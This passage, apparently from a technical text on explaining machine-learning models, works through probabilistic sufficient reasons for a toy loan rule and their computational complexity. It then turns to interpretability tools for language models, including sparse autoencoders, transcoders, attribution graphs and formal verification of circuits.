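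The hitting-set duality extends to these reasons. A strict model-level sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason of every possible applicant. A complete collection of decision-level reasons therefore determines the model-level ones, but an incomplete collection can give the wrong answer. If the lender's files contain no high earners with heavy debts, no applicant on file has credit history alone as a contrastive reason. Every contrastive reason on file then includes income or debt, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that credit history never matters.

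### Reasons that hold on average

In a model with many features, almost all of them matter to somebody, so the strict reason is often close to a list of all the inputs. The probabilistic version asks for less. A set K is a model-level sufficient reason at threshold δ if its global relevance, the chance that two random applicants who agree on K get the same decision, is at least δ. For the loan rule:

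| Features in K | Global relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 17/32 |
| Debt, or history | 9/16 |
| Debt and history | 5/8 |
| Income | 13/16 |
| Income and debt, or income and history | 7/8 |
| All three | 1 |

The first row matters because relevance always starts above 0. A lender that approves 90 per cent of applicants gives two random applicants the same decision 82 per cent of the time, so a reason with a relevance of 0.82 explains nothing about that lender.

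These numbers come from the same eight parts as the SHAP scores. Koriche and Bounia prove an identity which, for outputs of 0 and 1 and independent features, amounts to

relevance of K = 1 − 2 × (total variance of the parts that name a feature outside K)

For income alone, the parts that involve debt or history have a total variance of 6/64, and subtracting twice that from 1 gives 13/16. So the features that account for most of the variance also come closest to determining the decisions.

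The contrastive version fixes the features outside S, redraws those in S at random, and averages the chance that the decision changes. This average is 3/8 for income and 3/16 for debt and history together. Even redrawing all three features changes the decision with probability only 15/32, so an auditor who set a threshold of one half would find no contrastive reason.

### Why the average is easier to work with

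Bassan and colleagues (2026) show that when the explanations are probabilistic reasons, a whole model is often easier to explain than a single decision. This is because of how relevance changes as K grows.

Global relevance is monotone, which means that adding a feature never lowers it. Applicants with the same values on K form a group. If a share p of a group gets approved, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Splitting a group into smaller ones never lowers the average of this probability. Splitting all applicants by income, for instance, raises it from 17/32 to 13/16.

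For one person, relevance can instead fall, as it did for (1,0,1) when we fixed her debts as well as her income. The drop is larger for the refused applicant (1,0,0). Of all applicants, 5/8 are refused, but only 1/4 of those with a high income are, so fixing her income lowers the chance of the same outcome from 5/8 to 1/4. Fixing her debts as well raises it to 1/2, and fixing all three facts raises it to 1. The global average still goes up when we fix income, because the total rise in relevance for the applicants with low incomes and the approved applicants exceeds the fall for her.

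If the features are independent, global relevance is also supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. Debt adds 1/32 to the empty set, 1/16 to the set with only income, and 1/8 to the set with income and history. In the variance formula, a part counts towards the relevance of K once K contains all the features the part involves, so adding a feature to a larger set completes at least as many parts. The contrastive average is submodular instead, so a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one.

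Local relevance is neither submodular nor supermodular, because the amount a feature adds can shrink or grow when another feature is already fixed. For the refused applicant (0,0,1), holding her low income fixed adds 3/8 to the relevance when no other feature is fixed, 1/4 when her debts are already fixed, and 1/2 when her credit history is already fixed instead.

Monotonicity makes the deletion algorithm reliable again, because it guarantees that once no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be dropped either. At a threshold of 0.8 on the loan rule, the algorithm can drop history, leaving 7/8, and then debt, leaving 13/16. It can't drop income, so it returns income alone. The result is minimal but may not be unique. At 0.85, income with debt and income with history both qualify, and in larger models the number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially.

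### What is easy and what is hard

A polynomial algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The table combines the results of both papers by Bassan and his co-authors. As before, a minimal reason is not necessarily the smallest.

| Task | Model and data | Whole model | One decision |
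|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest strict sufficient reason | Decision tree | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Smallest strict sufficient reason | Neural network | NP-hard, but one verifier query per feature is enough | Harder still |
| Smallest strict sufficient reason | Linear model with yes/no inputs | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Minimal probabilistic sufficient reason | Decision tree, independent features | Polynomial | NP-hard |
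| Minimal probabilistic reason of either kind | Neural network or tree ensemble, fixed dataset | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Smallest probabilistic reason of either kind | Neural network or tree ensemble, fixed dataset with independent features | Polynomial to approximate | No bounded approximation unless P = NP |

Linear models are the exception to the pattern. In a scorecard that adds up points, we can easily explain one decision by listing the facts that contributed the most points. To know whether a fact worth one point ever changes a decision, we must check whether some combination of the other facts leaves an applicant exactly one point short. This is the subset-sum problem, which is hard to solve when there are many facts. Bassan and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that even a model people consider readable can therefore be hard to describe as a whole.

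The fifth row's surprisingly good result for neural networks is possible because the dataset is fixed. The program only has to average over the records in one file, which it can do for any model it can run. The result is proven only for that file, which may be a poor guide to future applicants. If the file records incomes to the dollar, few applicants share an income, so each is compared mostly with herself, and income alone gets a relevance close to 1 whatever the model does. Grouping incomes into bands avoids this, but the explanation then depends on the bands chosen.

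The approximation results in the last row use a greedy algorithm, which starts with no features and keeps adding the one that helps most. For contrastive reasons, its answer is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor of order ln |D|, where |D| is the number of records. For sufficient reasons, the factor has an additional term that depends on how much a feature's contribution changes with the features already chosen. Both results assume that the features in the file are independent. Taken literally, this is a severe restriction, because a file with exactly independent features contains every combination of their values, which is infeasible with thirty facts.

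NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so solvers can still explain many single decisions in seconds, as the tests on boosted trees showed. But it means nobody can promise a lender that a program will quickly find a short probabilistic reason for every refusal.

### Learning a model-level reason by asking the model

Koriche and Bounia avoid the fixed dataset by assuming independent features whose every combination can occur, and by letting the program run the model on inputs of its choice. Their algorithm has three steps:

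1. It searches for the large parts of the decomposition. It goes through the features in order, estimates the total variance of all parts that fit a partial pattern, and abandons patterns with too little. The total variance is limited, so few patterns survive at each step.
2. It discards the features that take part only in small parts.
3. It tries every set of at most k of the remaining features and returns the one with the highest estimated relevance.

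The search in the first step is meant to find interactions that a greedy program misses. Koriche and Bounia built a test in which one decoy feature helps a little on its own and a group of other features helps only when all are present, like the two coins whose combination determined the target. With a limit of three or more features, the greedy program selected the decoy and stopped in 28 of 30 runs. Their own program found the whole group in all 40 of its runs.

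On real data the advantage was much smaller. They trained small neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, after reducing every feature to a yes/no test. Their program found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy one in 211, but in the five datasets they report in detail, the relevance of the greedy program's set was never more than 0.018 below the best. With a limit of five features, their program took 4 to 41 minutes on those datasets, while the greedy one took less than a second. A developer with limited time could reasonably start with the greedy program, though an auditor looking for a hidden interaction has more reason to wait for the slower one.

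The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It is only that the relevance will be within 0.35 of the best possible, with a 10 per cent chance of failure. Relevance for a yes/no model always lies between 1/2 and 1, so a margin of 0.35 covers most of the range. The experiments also used 100 times fewer samples than the proof requires. They are good evidence that the method works on small tables of data, but the theorem allows much worse answers. With about 60 features, a run takes several hours, and the guarantee is trivial because the margin is larger than any gain in relevance a set of features could produce.

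For a network trained on German credit data, the best three tests were whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. If the features are independent, two random applicants with the same answers to all three get the same decision about 75 per cent of the time. The result can help a regulator choose which features to examine, but it does not explain an applicant's refusal because it does not show which answers lead to approval.

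### What the guarantee means for one person

The strict model-level reason guarantees that features outside it never affect anyone's decision, but it does not show an applicant which of the features inside it affected hers.

A probabilistic reason guarantees even less. If the lender told the refused applicant (1,0,0) that income largely determines its decisions, the statement would be true of the model but would draw her attention away from her debts and credit history, which are why she was refused.

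The average does limit how many people can be in her position. If global relevance is r, the share of applicants whose own relevance is t or less can be at most

(1 − r) / (1 − t)

With a global relevance of 0.99, up to 2 per cent of applicants could have a relevance of one half or less. Among 100,000 applicants, that is up to 2,000 people, and the guarantee allows all of them to belong to the same minority. A regulator should therefore ask for the relevance within each group it is concerned about, as well as the overall figure.

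A lender can also check a reason against an individual applicant. Finding a short reason for one decision is hard, but testing a given reason is easy if the features are independent. The program keeps the applicant's values for the features in K, draws the others at random from the baseline, and counts how often the decision stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 draws are enough to estimate the relevance of K for that applicant to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. For (1,0,0) and income, the estimate would be near 1/4, and the lender would know that this applicant needs a separate explanation.

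## Tracing a decision through features inside the network

Scores, reasons and decompositions computed from inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two networks that apply the loan rule through different internal units. The same problem arises on a larger scale in language models. When a model answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, it may have worked out that the state is Texas or memorized a link between the two cities.

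A language model represents each token of the text as a list of numbers called activations. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into each list, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each list separately. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

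### From activations to internal features

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, at 120 degrees to the others:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the second concept is present, the neurons' activations are −0.5 and 0.87, and we can't learn much from either value alone. But taking the inner product of these activations with each concept's direction gives scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting the negative scores to zero leaves only the second concept at full strength.

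A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples, without anyone telling it what the concepts are. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it as two equations, where x is the list of activations:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one internal feature. The encoder, W_enc, holds the direction used to measure each feature in x, and the decoder, W_dec, holds the direction each feature adds to x̂. The two b terms are constants, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping the number of active features small.

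The toy layer also shows why the result is imperfect. If the first two concepts are present together, the neuron values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder finds the right concepts but at half their strength, so its reconstruction is half as large as the actual neuron values. The method works best when few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites what the activations contain at one point. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation, by taking the input of an MLP and predicting its output through a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the input at layer ℓ and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output there, then

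a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E and D are the encoder and decoder, a(ℓ) holds the feature strengths, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on any one token.

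### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, a researcher collects the passages of text that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. The researcher can also check which output tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

Human labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found numerous mistakes in labels based on text examples alone when they plotted how the relevant features respond to all 10,000 additions of two numbers between 0 and 99. They had thought one feature meant that the sum ends in 5, but it actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Those sums also end in 5, so the examples fitted both labels. Most concepts can't be checked this way because nobody can list all the inputs.

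A feature's label can also be correct but irrelevant to the decision being traced. In the Dallas example, one of the features that respond to Texas is active on text about Texan law and government, and law has nothing to do with finding the capital.

### Building a graph for one prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

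The first step is to build a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads but substitutes the transcoder's features for the MLPs. When run on its own, this model often diverges from the original because its errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The researcher next adapts the replacement model to a single prompt. She runs the original model on the prompt, measures the difference between the transcoder's output and each MLP's true output, and adds it back as a constant, called an error term. She also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the divisors that the network uses to rescale its activations. The adjusted model then matches all the original's activations and outputs on this prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues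 compare the adjusted model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

Freezing these parts makes the direct influence of one active feature on another a simple product:

influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to feature t is the sum of the influences from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. These influences are the edges of the attribution graph, so the edges satisfy a form of completeness at every feature. An error term has edges going out but none coming in, so nobody can trace what caused it.

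Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the third step is pruning. A program converts the inputs of each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring signs, and then follows every path to the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets half its input from "Texas" and a tenth directly from "Dallas", and that "Texas" gets four fifths of its input from "Dallas". The total influence of "Dallas" is then 1/10 + 1/2 × 4/5, or one half. If the matrix A holds all the shares, the influence along paths of every length is

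A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The program keeps the nodes that together carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. For a prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, was 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87.

The researchers then group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group promotes the "Texas" group, which promotes "say Austin". A second chain runs from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses the two-step route and the direct one at the same time.

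All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. They fixed their labels and groups, then suppressed one group after another. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

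The interventions are a weaker test than they look, though. To change the output, the researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength, which never happens naturally, even though setting it to zero should have been enough. The experiment also freezes the same attention patterns as the graph, so the direct effects the graph predicts between features are almost certain to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important check.

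### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They say this share is hard to quantify, and they judged what counted as insight themselves. The cases they published are successes, which they use to show that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that the cases are typical of the model. They say that even in these cases their account captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

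In the best-known test of how closely a replacement model matches its original, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer research model, using the replacement model without error terms. They included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on easy text would probably be higher. The normalized reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent for the research model's transcoder and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

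They also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the research model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When they disturbed the original model and its prompt-specific replacement in the same way, the two responses pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew with each further layer, and the replacement's response could differ greatly in size from the original's. These results are averages over a few prompts and disturbances. A guarantee for every input in a region would require a certified bound.

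Some failures follow from the way the graph is built. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to features that are active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option, because that step depends on attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Later work by the same group partly explains this step by computing how much each attention head contributes to an edge. In another case, the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms.

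A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can be the reason for an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Explaining why the model invented an answer therefore requires finding what suppressed these features. The researchers found the features by comparing the Michael Jordan prompt with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", so they needed a second prompt for contrast before the graph could help.

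An auditor should therefore give little weight to a graph that reveals no problem. Lindsey and colleagues make this point about safety audits, where they see a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the relevant computation.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace decisions this way too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for models with open weights, and the *circuit-tracer* library computes the graphs and lets users set features to chosen values. A LessWrong forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt. A lender could spend that long on a disputed case but not on every refusal.

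### Why the shared weights are hard to read

A label is a feature-level explanation because it summarizes what one internal feature responds to across many inputs. A graph is a decision-level explanation because its feature strengths, attention patterns and error terms are specific to one prompt. Only the weights are the same for every prompt, so a model-level explanation has to come from them.

For the part of an influence that doesn't pass through attention, the weight is easy to compute. Add up what feature s writes to the layers before feature t, and take the inner product with the direction that t reads:

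V(s, t) = ⟨ sum of s's decoder directions before t, t's encoder direction ⟩

On any prompt, s contributes its strength times V(s, t) to the input of t. But most of these weights are meaningless. In the toy layer with three concepts and two neurons, a feature that writes the first direction has a weight of −0.5 to a feature that reads the second, even if the two concepts are unrelated. The weight exists only because three directions can't fit into two dimensions without overlapping. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In about 150 million tokens of text, they found that a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights connected features that were never active together.

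They filter out the interference by multiplying each weight by a statistic of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

V(s, t) × E[ strength of s × strength of t ] / E[ strength of t ]

The average, E, runs over a sample of text. Many more of the top connections then make sense, but the result now depends on the sample as well as the weights. A connection that matters only on rare inputs may not appear in the sample. Worse, if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter sets their connection to zero even though it has a strong effect. The "can't answer" features depend on such connections.

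Restricting the inputs works better. On the 10,000 addition problems, most of the weights between the relevant features were interpretable. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The label, the graph and the weights are fairly consistent here, but the domain is small enough that the researchers could check every feature on every input.

Liu and Deng interpret single features directly from the weights, without sampled text. They multiply the direction a feature reads by the model's input vocabulary to find the tokens that tend to switch it on, and the direction it writes by the output vocabulary to find the tokens it promotes. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so its role is clear without any examples.

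Most features are harder to interpret. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. By this test, about 24 per cent of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B have a coherent output meaning. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changes with them. In the Gemma models, semantic features are common in the first and last layers and rarer in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognize input tokens dominate the early layers, and features that promote output tokens dominate the late ones.

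To check that the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic features per layer in two models. They compared each with a non-semantic feature that wrote an equally large vector at the same position. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the semantic feature had the larger effect on the score of its own top token. The median effects were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

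This confirms the interpretation for features that act on particular tokens. For the rest, Liu and Deng measure how a feature's output changes what the next layer's attention heads attend to, and find that this role peaks in the middle layers. Labels based on text examples are probably least informative there, because a feature can direct attention without standing for any word. But their account describes features one at a time and doesn't show how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

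### Testing whether the levels join

A few graphs would be enough to describe the mechanism behind a task if it were the same on every prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Their program, ACC++, needs no replacement model. It splits the input to each attention head into signals. Each signal is what one earlier component writes in one direction that the head reads. The program ranks the signals by Integrated Gradients and removes the highest-ranked until the head stops attending to a given token. The removed signals are much like a contrastive reason for the head's choice, though not necessarily a minimal one. The program then repeats the process for the components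 that sent them.

The circuits were small, averaging 85 components and 154 signals in GPT-2 Small, but they differed between prompts. They depended heavily on the order of the two names in GPT-2 Small, and on minor changes of wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into several languages, the model reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them. More closely related languages had more similar circuits.

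An explanation that lists only the components involved would therefore look much the same across languages, even though the components do different things in them. The evidence comes from models of at most 2 billion parameters and mainly from one task, and larger models may share more between prompts. Automatically written descriptions reliably matched 63, 50 and 31 per cent of the signals in the three models tested, and the largest model had the lowest percentage.

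Even on a single prompt, a graph may fail to predict what happens after a small change. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two, and the top three scores are 5, 3.1 and 3. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.9, that feature drops to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 3. The graph predicts only that the second feature will weaken slightly.

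Li tested this on five public pairs of autoencoders at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Switching off one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the change, measured by squared size. In one pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Selecting the features again from the same predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121.

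However, the corrected method was worse at predicting the model's output in a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activations than the model made, so some of the switching comes from the autoencoder's selection rule and isn't matched by an equal change in the model. The problem is smaller in an autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score. Its features fade in and out gradually, and those that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the change. Anthropic's transcoders have a fixed threshold for each feature, so their features can also jump, but Li's measurements don't show how often.

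Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure behaviour directly instead of looking at the next layer's features. They take the 16 most active features at one position in the text, remove random subsets of them, and record the effect on the model's output. For each prompt, they fit a sum of single-feature effects to 256 subsets and test it on 128 others. They then measure the share of the variation that the sum fails to explain. This applies the functional decomposition to internal features instead of input features. For the loan rule, with all eight profiles equally likely, interactions make up 4/15 of the variance, so the sum would leave about 27 per cent unexplained.

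Language models were often much closer to a plain sum. For subject-verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, the median share was about 2 per cent. It was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and it was higher for recalling facts than for copying text or making verbs agree. Adding pairwise interactions improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 main comparisons, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was much larger when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer answers on a difficult exam benchmark, where adding pairs raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

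For a single prompt, a developer can therefore often add up the effects of removing individual features. The sums don't carry over to the whole model, because Ma and colleagues fit a new sum for every prompt.

### The model's own units or products of the tool

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are in an organism, though they admit that what counts as a feature remains fuzzy. The sceptical view is that features are one convenient way to divide up the activations, and that another tool would divide them differently.

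Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic provide some of the best evidence for the sceptics. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each candidate responded to only some. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so the number of "say during" features depends partly on how large a transcoder the researcher chose to train.

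The type of transcoder also affects the graph. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged the whole chain into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model contains this loop, their graph misrepresents it.

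Training the same tool twice also gives different results. Li transferred graphs between autoencoders trained from different random starting values, and much of each graph was lost when each autoencoder kept only the features it had selected. But the lost part lay on features just below the selection cutoff. The second autoencoder had learned similar directions, so the autoencoders differ less than it appears from the graphs.

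There is also evidence that some ways of dividing up the activations are better than others. Ma and colleagues compared the learned features with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions that preserved their total. The learned features had the smaller unexplained share in all 18 comparisons, for example 2 per cent against 12 per cent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Other methods also find some of the same structure. The addition features broadly match the rules of thumb that an earlier study had found in raw neurons. The signals that Franco and colleagues extract without training an autoencoder are nearly as easy to describe as autoencoder features. An automated judge matched descriptions to text with a median accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent for the signals, compared with 76 per cent for autoencoder features.

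This evidence shows that features aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are the model's own units, because random mixtures are a weak comparison. Suppose that, in the network with one unit for "low debt or a long history", the layer also carries the two facts separately. A large enough autoencoder could then learn three features, for applicants with low debt only, a long history only, or both. Each would have an accurate label, and removing its contribution to the layer could reverse a high earner's approval. But the network has a single unit where the autoencoder has three features. Interventions can therefore confirm that a feature has an effect without confirming that the network separates the same cases.

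Claims about groups of features are more robust than claims about single features. The claim "the model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas" is supported by a group of features and by a change in the model's answer, and it could still hold if a different transcoder split the group in another way. The claim "the model has a feature for Texan law" might not hold after retraining. Developers who need units fixed in advance can try to build them into the network during training instead of looking for them afterwards.

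## Proving that an internal explanation matches the network

Researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside a language model, and it answered "Sacramento". This was good evidence about that prompt, but it did not show whether the same explanation holds for a slightly different one. Similarly, testing a circuit, the part of a network said to produce a behaviour, on only a sample of inputs does not show whether it explains the behaviour on other inputs.

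Suppose a lender's network turns an income of x thousand dollars into points:

f(x) = x − 10 × max(0, x − 52)

The last term comes from a neuron that outputs 0 for incomes up to 52. A researcher who tests applicants earning 40, 50 and 52 could leave that neuron out of the circuit and still match the network exactly on all three. At an income of 53, the circuit gives 53 points but the network gives 43.

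Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often a circuit that matches the network on a few images also matches it on nearby ones. In four small image networks, they ran a standard search that removes components as long as the remaining circuit's output stays close to the full network's on three test images. A verifier then checked whether the two outputs stayed close on every image within a tiny distance of those three. Depending on the network, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits passed.

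### Checking a circuit over a whole region

Running a circuit by itself requires some value for each component outside it. Filling in these values is called patching, and researchers usually patch with zeros or averages. Hadad and colleagues define one guarantee for a fixed patch. For a tolerance δ, it requires

| circuit(z, patched with fixed values) − f(z) | ≤ δ for every input z in the region

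With a tolerance of 2 points and the lender's neuron patched with 0, this is true throughout the income range from 50 to 52.2, but not throughout the range from 50 to 53.

Zero may be an unusual value for a component, so a circuit that works only with zeros is poor evidence that the other components don't matter. Another guarantee therefore allows any values that the network itself produces somewhere in the region:

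| circuit(x, patched with the values from z) − f(x) | ≤ δ for every input z in the region

Suppose an applicant earns 50 and the region covers incomes from 50 to 53. The missing neuron's value can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the circuit gives her between 40 and 50 points, while the network gives her 50. The circuit fails this test, although patching with 0 gives exactly the right answer for her.

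A verifier normally checks one network, but both guarantees compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. To check a fixed patch, they feed the same input to both halves and test whether any input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than δ. To check all feasible patches, they run the full network on z, give the copy the resulting values of the components outside the circuit, and run the copy on x. They can also check both guarantees in one query.

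### Four grades of minimality

The whole network matches itself perfectly, so a matching circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues define a third guarantee, minimality, in four grades. They illustrate these with a network that has two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2, and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Pairs of equal components cancel, so the output is always x2. Components outside the circuit count as 0.

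| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the match | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | v1 |

The full network is a better example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because v6 can be removed. The paper uses the circuit v1 to v5, but none of those five can be removed alone, so that circuit is also locally minimal.

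The grades of minimality require different amounts of work. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of verifier queries that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Passing through the components repeatedly until no more can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of queries can grow quadratically.

One pass of deletion was enough to find a sufficient reason from which no group of features could be dropped, but it may not be enough to find a circuit from which no group of components can be dropped. In the XOR network, deletion removes v6 and then stops with five components, although v1 alone matches the network. It stops there because adding a component can break a match, as adding v2 to v1 does.

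Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass is again enough for subset-minimality under three conditions. The circuit must satisfy the input and patching guarantees together, and the patching region must contain the input region. The network must also be able to produce, on a single input, any mixture of the values its components take on two different inputs. This last condition is demanding, and the XOR network fails it because v2 and v3 are always equal, so no input sets v2 to 1 and v3 to 0.

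Under the same conditions, the hitting-set duality that holds for reasons also holds for circuits. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the match, and a smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Knowing only some of the blocking sets is enough to compute a lower limit on the circuit's size. In tests on 50 images of digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons, some of the circuits found by deletion were exactly this size, so no smaller circuit was possible.

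### Results on four small networks

The table compares the circuits from the sampled search with those from a search that calls the verifier at every step. A filter is a component that detects one small pattern anywhere in an image. The region is defined by the most that any input value may change.

| Network | Components | Region | Sampled circuits that pass | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
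|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small colour photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second. All the proved circuits pass, but they have one to three extra components on average. The verifier had 45 seconds for each query, and the pass rates exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which it ran out of time.

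Sampled circuits fail less often when a match is defined less strictly. For the digits, the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the network's. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep half of its lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed. Sampling is therefore less risky than the table suggests for a developer who only needs the circuit to predict the same digit.

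On the digits, the sampled circuits contained, on average, less than one neuron that the proved circuits lacked, so the two differed mostly because the sampled search left parts out. Both searches tried the components in the same order, though, which makes overlap more likely.

Proofs over a larger region are still valid, but the proved circuits are less useful as explanations because they include almost the whole network. When each input value for the digits could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons. For aircraft taxiing, doubling the allowed change to 0.01 raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters.

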